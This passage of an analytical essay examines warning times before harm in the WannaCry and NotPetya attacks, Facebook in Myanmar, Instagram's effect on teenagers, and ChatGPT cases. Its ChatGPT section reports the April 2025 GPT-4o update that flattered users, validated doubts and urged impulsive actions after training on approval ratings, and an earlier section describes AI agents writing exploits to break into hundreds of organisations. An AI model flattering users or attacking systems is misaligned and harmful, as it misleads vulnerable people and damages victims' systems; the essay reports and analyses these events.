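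NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, saw the danger and alerted trusts to the patch on 17 March, 56 days before the attack, and again on 28 April. But it had no power to make trusts install the patch, and neither the agency nor the Department of Health had a formal way to find out which trusts had done so. Before the attack, NHS Digital had also carried out voluntary security inspections at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

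The trusts' recognised warning could have been as long as 56 days, but the National Audit Office does not record when staff at the infected trusts read the alerts or how they interpreted them. NHS Digital sent 39 alerts between March and May 2017, about three a week, so staff had many to read. The alert of 28 April deserved more attention than most, because by then anyone could download the exploit.

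Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Only about 5 percent of NHS computers and devices still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, and some of these were inside scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Trusts could also have kept the worm out with properly managed firewalls, whether or not they had patched their machines.

The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between whether a trust was infected and how inspectors rated its leadership, but infected trusts tended to be large. Some trusts explained that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to combine, and WannaCry could spread automatically through a large internal network. NHS Digital found that trusts had generally overestimated their readiness and had not thought of a cyber attack as a risk to patients.

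NHS Digital said the infected organisations could have protected themselves with "relatively simple action". That description fits one computer better than a large hospital, where a bad update can also stop work, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Testing a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere is sensible, but it doesn't usually take eight weeks, and caution about updates would not explain the neglected firewalls.

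### The kill switch

The first trusts reported trouble in the late morning of 12 May. NHS England's emergency team learned of it at 1:06 p.m. and declared a major incident at 4:00 p.m., but officials did not settle who would lead the response until 6:45 p.m. The Department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally. Many trusts had lost their email or turned it off, so they could not receive advice that way, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

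Of the 80 disrupted trusts, 46 had not reported an infection. Many of these had shut down systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. The shutdowns were reasonable, since the trusts could not tell whether they would be infected next, but they added considerably to the disruption.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher outside the NHS, stopped the worm by accident that evening. WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and locked the computer only if it got no answer. Hutchins registered the address to track infections, which activated this kill switch everywhere at once. Hospitals did not have to find or repair their infected computers for it to work, but it could not unlock files that the worm had already encrypted.

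The timing was also lucky. Twenty-nine of the 34 locked-out trusts were in the north, the Midlands and the east, and NHS England believes this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. Computers at another 21 trusts tried to contact the address but did not lock. Some may have been infected after Hutchins registered it, although security staff making checks could have produced the same traffic.

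On the day of the attack, NHS England also required trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or repaired their systems, a confirmation nobody had required in the previous eight weeks. Even so, by the evening of Sunday 14 May only 44 percent of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches.

NotPetya came 46 days after WannaCry had shown that the flaw was dangerous. It had no remote kill switch. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and it spread from there to halt port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk. NotPetya used the leaked exploit, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including some that had the patch, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole company. The accounting update also infected customers who had installed it promptly. Prompt updating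 carried the same risk in 2024, when a backdoor was hidden in XZ Utils, a common piece of open-source software.

### From 63 days to minus seven

The warning a patch gives has shortened since 2017. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, calculates the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* the later ones.

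| Period | Average time from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average time from patch to exploitation can fall below zero because it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch on average, and other flaws 30 days after it. If 40 percent of the flaws are zero-days, the average is 10 days. If 70 percent are, it is minus 5 days. The average has fallen by 15 days even though attackers are no faster at exploiting patched flaws.

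Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample, or 70 percent, were zero-days, and that better detection may be one reason for the high share. If investigators now catch zero-days that they would once have missed, the average time to exploit falls without any change in what attackers do, which may explain part of the decline.

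But attackers have become faster at exploiting patched flaws too. In earlier years, at least a quarter of these flaws went more than six months without a known attack, according to CPO Magazine. In 2023, only two of 41 did. Attackers exploited 12 percent of the 41 within a day of the patch's release, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. A company that always patched within a week would have fixed about seven in ten of them before the first known attack. Installing patches faster would not have prevented the first attacks on the 97 zero-days.

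The newest figures are inconsistent. Rapid7, another security firm, found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This may not mean that exploitation has sped up sharply. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, about 109 of 138 flaws, or 79 percent, were either zero-days or patched flaws exploited within a week. If Rapid7 also counts zero-days, its figure is no worse than Mandiant's was three years earlier.

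VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports much slower exploitation. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited software flaws, found new evidence in the first half of 2026 that 495 flaws had been exploited. It measures time to exploitation from the day each flaw appeared in the public catalogue of software flaws.

| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
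|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

VulnCheck's median of 80 days and Mandiant's average of minus seven can both be right, because they describe different groups of flaws. Mandiant's 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it left out older flaws that attackers had just started to use. VulnCheck counts a flaw when evidence of exploitation first appears, however old the flaw is. Mandiant's figures are a better guide to how soon attackers might use a new flaw, and VulnCheck's show how long an old one stays dangerous.

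In VulnCheck's table, zero-days made up a smaller share than in 2025. But among the flaws that attackers exploited only after publication, the share exploited within 31 days rose from 13 to 20 percent. Prompt patching makes the most difference for this group.

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports Moody's finding that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. An organisation that took 87 days to install the Windows patch of March 2017 would have been exposed to WannaCry, which struck 59 days after the patch's release, but would have finished before NotPetya struck on day 105.

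Most published flaws never lead to a known attack. Even among flaws disclosed in 2023 that had public exploit code, 72 percent had no known exploitation by the time of Mandiant's report, which is close to the false alarm ratio of American tornado warnings. These false alarms are a reason to wait before patching, but responding to one usually takes an afternoon of maintenance, and the patch remains useful if an attack comes later.

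The time available after a break-in has shrunk as well. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand over their access to another group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders sometimes have longer to respond, and in one case that Mandiant investigated, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand. But a security team that leaves a minor first infection until the next morning will often be too late.

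### AI and the time to exploit

A patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This used to take skill and time, which gave defenders some of their warning, but AI models can now do much of this analysis.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an attack that the security firm GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim's system in under four hours. When the main campaign began the next morning, they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about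 half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap model with openly available weights, so its developer could not have stopped the attack by closing an account.

WannaCry struck in 2017, 28 days after a finished exploit leaked. In 2026 the agents had to write their own exploits, yet they reached their first victim little more than four days after disclosure. The comparison is loose, because the people behind WannaCry may not have been in a hurry. The 2026 attack was also much smaller, and it worked through a list of targets instead of spreading by itself. But researchers at the University of Toronto have demonstrated a computer worm run by local AI models.

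The wider statistics show a smaller effect so far. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year breaches were the direct result of AI. CyberScoop reports that, in VulnCheck's analysis of the first half of 2026, flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely to be exploited than others. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier models are for now "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage", because they help software makers find flaws before attackers do.

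Garrity's evidence concerns who finds the flaws, though, not how fast attackers can use them. If people discovered the two print-server flaws, they would count as ordinary flaws in VulnCheck's comparison, even though AI agents wrote the exploits. But VulnCheck's own figures show that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. AI may be part of the reason, but the median could also have fallen because attackers were using fewer old flaws.

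VulnCheck's figures also end in June, two months before the print-server attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. By late 2026, there is therefore fairly good evidence that AI affects speed, but nobody has shown how many days of the decline are due to it.

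Even the print-server attack left some time to patch. A company could have tested the patch on a few machines on the first day, installed it everywhere else on the second, and still been ahead of the agents. Two flaws in the web language PHP left less time. Details leaked in October 2026 before the patch was ready, and Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit the flaws reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the public disclosure. Working break-ins followed within three days. Website owners who waited for the disclosure would have been too late, but automatic updates might have protected their servers before they heard of the problem.

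## Facebook's feed in Myanmar and Instagram's effect on teenagers

Facebook had years to deal with hate speech in Myanmar, whereas attackers exploited the PHP flaws of October 2026 before they were patched. Researchers and local groups had been telling Facebook since 2013 that people were using the site to spread hatred of Muslims, and particularly of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 25 August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson against the Rohingya. The campaign drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar critical hearings in Rohingya genocide case* (2026).

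### The warnings from 2013 to 2015

In 2012 only 1.1 percent of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government opened the telephone market the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Many people used no other site. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports these facts and the dates of the main warnings.

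| Date | Warning | Time before 25 August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, meets a Facebook vice president | 3 years 9 months |
| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher, begins months of calls and messages with Facebook staff | 3 years 5 months |
| July 2014 | Two men die in riots in Mandalay | 3 years 1 month |
| March 2015 | Schissler gives a talk at Facebook's headquarters | 2 years 5 months |
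| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of a technology hub in Yangon, gives another | 2 years 3 months |

The Mandalay riots followed a false rumour, spread on Facebook and elsewhere, that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman. The government asked a consultant, Chris Tun, to contact Facebook. He could not get through at first, and the government briefly blocked the site, a crude way to interrupt the rumour's spread. Facebook later agreed to act on false stories that officials emailed to it, but Tun said the officials had to translate the posts into English first.

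In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 it had about four, or one for every 1.8 million users in Myanmar. Most of the people who had been checking Burmese posts spoke English. Activists complained for six weeks about a post that showed an aid worker's photograph and called him a traitor. A Facebook employee finally explained that the company had rejected their request because they had reported the photograph and not the words above it. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times* (2018) describes the similar trouble that UN investigators later had over calls for the murder of a human rights worker.

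### Between two and four years of recognised warning

It is hard to say when someone at Facebook with the power to act first understood the danger. Callan says the vice president connected her with a project to extend internet access and with staff who dealt with outside groups, but with nobody "who could deal with the actual problem". Facebook did not comment on the meeting. Madden's talk in May 2015 is a safer date to use. He says he meant it "to sound the alarm", and about a dozen employees attended in person, including Mia Garlick, who by 2018 was the company's policy director for the region.

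| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available warning | Anti-Rohingya posts during the violence of June 2012 | Army campaign, 25 August 2017 | 5.2 years |
| Recognised warning | Meeting of November 2013 or talk of May 2015 | Army campaign, 25 August 2017 | 3.8 or 2.3 years |
| Response time | Meeting of November 2013 or talk of May 2015 | Facebook bans army leaders, 27 August 2018 | 4.8 or 3.3 years |

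The margin is about minus one year. It might be worse, because the army had already attacked about ten villages in late 2016, and dating the harm from then would shorten both warnings by most of a year. The containment date is also generous. CyberScoop reported that on 27 August 2018 Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, its television network, and pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers. But that month Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims in Myanmar, some up to six years old.

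Facebook spent most of its response time deciding to respond. By June 2018 a contractor had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar, one for every 300,000 users. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found 13 percent of the hate speech it removed there, and users reported the rest. Facebook's share rose to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2018 (quoted by Global Voices) and 63 percent in the third, when it acted on about 64,000 items (Facebook 2018). These percentages leave out everything the company failed to remove, and its software would have been worse in 2015. But hiring people who can read Burmese takes no new technology. If Facebook had started the same effort after Madden's talk, it would have completed a year of it well before the campaign.

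In Turner's terms, Facebook's main failure was not responding to warnings it had perceived. In the company's defense, Madden and the others warned of hate speech and riots, and nobody has shown that they foresaw a campaign by the army. Facebook also received millions of user reports a week, and nobody has counted how many equally grave warnings from other countries were not followed by harm, so the false alarm ratio is unknown. But a warning from a founder who flies in from Yangon to brief a dozen employees is much rarer than a flagged post.

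Garlick told Reuters in 2018 that Facebook had been "too slow to respond". That November, Facebook published the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a consultancy. Facebook had paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), Warofka accepted on the company's behalf that it had not done enough before that year to stop people using the site to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the assessment itself contained less of an admission than the headlines suggested.

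### How ranking by engagement spreads hostile posts

Facebook's software predicts which posts each user will react to and puts those near the top, instead of simply showing posts in the order people wrote them. As an invented example of how this can go wrong, suppose a like earns a post 1 point, a comment 4 and a share 6.

| Post | Likes | Comments | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 60 | 5 | 2 | 92 |
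| A false rumour about a neighbour | 20 | 30 | 15 | 230 |

The rumour scores two and a half times as high as the recipe, although three times as many people liked the recipe. More people then see the rumour and some of them comment, which raises its score again, in a feedback loop much like the one in the flash crash. Comments that object to the rumour also raise its score, so if ten of the thirty comments point out that it is false, those ten add 40 points.

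Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes stickers with slogans such as "Think before you share", which Facebook released in 2014 for people in Myanmar to post under hateful messages. Activists noticed that the software treated the stickers as a sign of interest and showed those messages to more people.

### Ranking, access and army propaganda

How much of the violence ranking caused is another matter, because cheap internet access and organised army propaganda spread over the same few years.

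Hatred of the Rohingya did not depend on Facebook. At least 80 people died in the riots of June 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. But access to Facebook can by itself make violence more likely. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts in Germany coincided with more attacks on refugees, especially in towns where many people used Facebook. The link weakened sharply during local internet outages. That result concerns access to Facebook, and it would hold equally well if the feed had been chronological.

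Myanmar's army had spent years using Facebook to spread false news and hate propaganda, according to a New York Times investigation that Transcend summarises. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) discusses a "Facebook military network" and considers anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors bearing on genocidal intent. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that the court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. Because the court was judging a state, it did not need to determine how much Facebook's feed had contributed. Pages with millions of followers would have reached a large audience however the feed ordered posts.

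The most direct evidence about ranking itself comes from Amnesty International, which cites an internal Meta investigation into a video by U Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against the Rohingya. More than 70 percent of the views came from people to whom Facebook had suggested the video after they watched something else, so most of the audience had not gone looking for it. But the investigation dates from 2020, three years after the campaign, and it doesn't show that watching the video led anyone to take part in an attack.

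Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test feed ranking directly in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* During the 2020 American election, they gave some users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the usual one. After three months, people with the chronological feed had seen less abusive language on Facebook but more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes had not measurably changed. This is some evidence against strong claims about the effects of ranking. It does not transfer well to Myanmar, because the experiment changed the feeds of scattered individuals in a country with plenty of other news, whereas a rumour does its damage by spreading through a whole town.

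The UN's investigators wavered on how much social media had contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Their chairman told reporters in March 2018 that it had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In their August report, the investigators called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" but said the extent to which posts had led to violence still had to be examined, according to Silicon Republic. The August position was the better judgement, because ranking probably widened the audience for hatred, but nobody has shown how much less violence there would have been without it.

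Meta, Facebook's parent company, has long replied that its platform was neutral, that malicious people misused it, and that its own failure was inadequate moderation, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). "Neutral" seems the wrong word for software that chooses what people see. Even if Meta's account is right, the company had years of warning about posts that its own rules forbade. Two Rohingya women sued over the algorithms and lost in an American appeals court because of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. That ruling did not settle whether the algorithms caused harm. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta is opposing the women's request for a rehearing.

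### What Instagram's own researchers found

The warnings about Myanmar came from outside the company, but those about Instagram, which Meta also owns, came from its own staff. In a 2019 slide, they told colleagues that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The public learned of this about two years later, in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published it and other internal research in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls*, using documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied.

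The finding was weaker than it sounded. A later slide, from March 2020, put the figure at 32 percent of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies, which is fewer than one in three of all girls. The company replied that it had asked about twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on every one except body image, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It added that some of the slides drew on only 40 teenagers. More basically, a girl who says that an app made her feel worse cannot know how she would have felt without it.

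Meta had begun work that might have answered this question. In 2020 it arranged for people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project, and the results became public only in November 2025, in court filings. Meta says the method was flawed, and it has a point, because people who know they have quit may expect to feel better. But researchers usually respond to a flawed study by running a better one.

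### How large is the effect on teenagers?

Outside scientists agree more about the measured correlations than about how to describe them. *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge object that such averages mix television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link for girls on social media is several times as strong.

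A correlation of either size could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Two recent studies each followed a group of children over time to see whether heavier use or unhappiness came first, and their results differ. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. Children whose use rose tended to have more symptoms of depression a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, published in early 2026, found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

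Studies in which people's access changes are more informative, though most of them cover adults. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares colleges that had it with colleges that did not yet have it, and estimates that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no ranked feed for almost all of that time, so students were presumably reacting to one another rather than to an algorithm.

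In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Their mood improved by 0.041 standard deviations more than that of people who left for one week, and women under 25 seemed to account for most of the gain. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, pooled the experiments up to 2024 and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt replied that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, which was too short for people to get over missing the app.

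On this evidence, the average effect is small, and probably harmful for young women. It is poorly measured for girls aged 12 to 15, the group most important to the argument. A small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority.

### The American trials of 2026

Juries began hearing the evidence in March 2026. The first two verdicts came on consecutive days, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The sources for the other outcomes are Ortutay and Yu's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

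| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury finds that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health; $375 million |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent towards one young woman; $6 million |
| 6 August | New Mexico judge orders another $567 million, mostly for treating young people |
| 26 August | Meta settles with 47 states for $17 billion and promises stronger child-safety measures |
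| 30 October | Meta settles with a second teenager as the next Los Angeles trial begins |

By October, nearly every state and territory had joined the settlement, which had grown to $18 billion (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The $25 billion in that title is for a separate case about privacy, which also covered misleading statements about hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta denies designing its apps to addict children. It appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*) and says it will appeal in New Mexico.

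The verdicts do not settle the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence harmed one woman, which could be true even if the average effect is near zero, and a settlement does not establish cause. The cases do help date the response. About seven years passed between the 2019 slide and the promises of August 2026. Meta would date its response to September 2024, when it introduced restricted accounts for teenagers, which is still about five years after the slide.

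### Harm with no starting time

This evidence doesn't give a value for recognised warning, because the harm has no clear starting date. Instagram launched in 2010, and depression among American teenagers was rising within a few years, for reasons that remain in dispute. If Instagram contributed from the start, the harm began most of a decade before the warning, and the value would be negative.

It makes more sense to draw a timeline for each user. The two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case, whom the court calls K.D.B. and S.J., were 18 and 16 in October 2026 and say they started on the apps other than YouTube at about nine. That was around 2017 for K.D.B., two years before the slide, and around 2019 for S.J., the year of the slide. A child who joined in 2022 did so three years after it. Late recognition is therefore more useful here than in a blackout, where everyone loses power in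 the same few minutes. It can still come in time for some people, though each year of delay makes it too late for another group of children.

The harm is also almost impossible to notice in a small group. Suppose ten percent of teenagers have symptoms bad enough to need help, and an app worsens everyone's mental health by the 0.085 standard deviations found at the colleges. If symptoms follow the usual bell curve, the share rises to about 11.6 percent. That is nearly 160,000 extra cases among ten million teenagers, but only about half a case in a class of thirty. No teacher or doctor could notice the increase, and a parent whose daughter became ill could not tell whether she was one of the extra cases.

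To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, an experiment needs about 4,300 people, half of whom give up the app. (The number needed in each half is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the effect.) A school could not run such an experiment, but for Meta it would be a small study, and the company can also see what each person did in the app. The people best placed to warn of a slow harm are therefore often employees of the company that profits from the product, and their findings go to managers who can decline to follow them up.

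In Myanmar, the same gap existed between the company and outsiders. Callan, Schissler and Madden could see the hatred because they could read the posts or worked with people who could, but they had no way to remove them, while most of the staff who could remove posts could not read them. A rule requiring companies to report individual serious incidents would not have closed the gap in either case, because no single post or unhappy teenager would have counted as a serious incident.

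## Chatbot conversations that signalled danger

Meta needed surveys and experiments to find out how Instagram affected teenagers. A chatbot company may have the warning in writing, because users describe their moods and plans in messages that its software scans as they arrive. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involve OpenAI's ChatGPT. In two of them, OpenAI's testers or staff noticed something wrong beforehand. In the third, a lawsuit alleges that the company's software detected a problem beforehand.

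### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

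OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

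Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of personality and skills such as mathematics and coding, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model before release also seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

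The trial on users was weak evidence because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training score. A user who enjoys flattery will press thumbs-up in both training and the trial. CrowdStrike's 2024 tests had a similar defect, since none of the test patterns covered the field that later crashed its customers' computers.

OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call", but the testers' remark was vague, and nobody has published how often testers make such remarks about versions that turn out to be fine. The stronger criticism is that waiting would have done little harm, because nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT. Delaying a security update, by contrast, can leave customers open to attack.

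OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff had noticed problems with the model's behaviour. That night they changed its standing instructions, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. If harm is counted from the first day of release, staff recognised the problem about three days after harm began (a warning time of minus three days) and took about two more days to finish responding. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when trial results look good.

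Signs of the wider problem had appeared earlier. An article on the MIT Media Lab's website reports that in March 2025 OpenAI executives were getting emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. The same month, a study by the lab and OpenAI reported troubling findings about heavy users. OpenAI's safety researchers considered nudging people to take breaks from very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and OpenAI did not pursue the idea for months.

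### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, thirteen days before the GPT-4o update, so the update played no part in his death. He had been using an earlier version of the same model. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and amended their claim in October.

Matthew and Maria Raine allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's software checked every message their son exchanged with ChatGPT and flagged 377 for self-harm content. According to the complaint, 181 of these had confidence scores above 50 percent and 23 had scores above 90 percent, and flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The Raines also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent the messages to a human reviewer, but did neither.

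If these figures are right, the available warning was about four months, or about three if the harm is dated from the earlier self-harm in March that the complaint describes. There was no recognised warning, because that requires a person to understand the danger, and a confidence score doesn't show that anyone did. The flags would resemble Knight Capital's 97 unread emails, except that they described the danger far more plainly.

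The complaint also alleges that the software gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero. A program that scores each item separately can miss a danger that would be obvious to someone who had read the previous months of messages. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in August 2025, saying in a statement quoted in the complaint that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

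OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing on 25 November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In this reply, OpenAI hardly disputes that there was a warning, since ChatGPT would not have urged him to seek help so often unless his messages had repeatedly suggested that he needed it.

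The Raines have asked for a jury trial. Their figures are still allegations, as is their claim that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in the months before the death (Ostrovsky, *TIME*, 2025). A week after the original suit, OpenAI announced changes that included moving some sensitive conversations to more careful models, adding protections for teenagers and letting users name a trusted contact (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

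### How many false alarms to expect

The complaint cites OpenAI's statement that its software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of good detection because such content is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85 percent of users.

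It is more useful to know what share of real cases a detector catches and what share of everyone else it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the rarity of the condition. Write S for a user who shows the signs and F for a flag:

P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | not S) × P(not S)]

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of the users who show the signs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Then

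P(S | F) = (0.90 × 0.0015) ÷ (0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) = 0.12

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder converts OpenAI's 0.15 percent into 1.2 million people. The detector would catch 1.08 million of them and wrongly flag almost 8 million others, so 88 percent of its flags would be false alarms, compared with about 70 percent of American tornado warnings.

Most people who show these signs are probably not in immediate danger. OpenAI did not estimate how many are, so suppose it is one in a hundred, or 12,000 people a week, and that the detector catches 90 percent of them too. The table shows how the results change as the detector wrongly flags fewer other people.

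| Other users wrongly flagged | People flagged each week | Flagged per person who shows the signs | Flagged per true emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.07 million | 8.4 | 840 |
| 0.1% | 1.88 million | 1.7 | 174 |
| 0.01% | 1.16 million | 1.1 | 107 |
| None | 1.08 million | 1 | 100 |

Even the detector in the bottom row, which never flags anyone without the signs, flags 100 people for each emergency. Reducing that number would require some way to tell which of the people who use suicidal language are about to act on it, which better recognition of the language cannot provide.

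If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag in the top row, OpenAI would need about 21,600 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning. Sending the police to everyone flagged in the top row would mean nine million visits a week. Even in the bottom row, police would have to make more than a million visits to reach 10,800 people in danger.

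People who expect strangers to read their messages may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and their chats would then no longer give any warning. Users were angry in 2025 to learn that OpenAI scanned their chats and might report threats against others to the police, as Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response. If there are 840 flags for each real emergency, a response is worthwhile only if the good it does the person in danger is more than 839 times the harm it does each of the others. Showing a helpline number could easily meet that standard because the other 839 people can ignore it, but sending police unannounced to everyone flagged probably could not.

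Repeated flags make it more likely that a user shows the signs. Before any flag, the odds are about 1 to 666. Each flag from the hypothetical detector multiplies them by 90 (90 percent divided by 1 percent), so one flag brings them to about 1 to 7 and a second to about 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent. This assumes that the flags are independent, which they would not be. A novelist writing about suicide, for example, might set off the software every day. But a count that rises steeply over four months, as the Raines allege, is much better evidence than any single message. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company has improved ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs that build up over long conversations.

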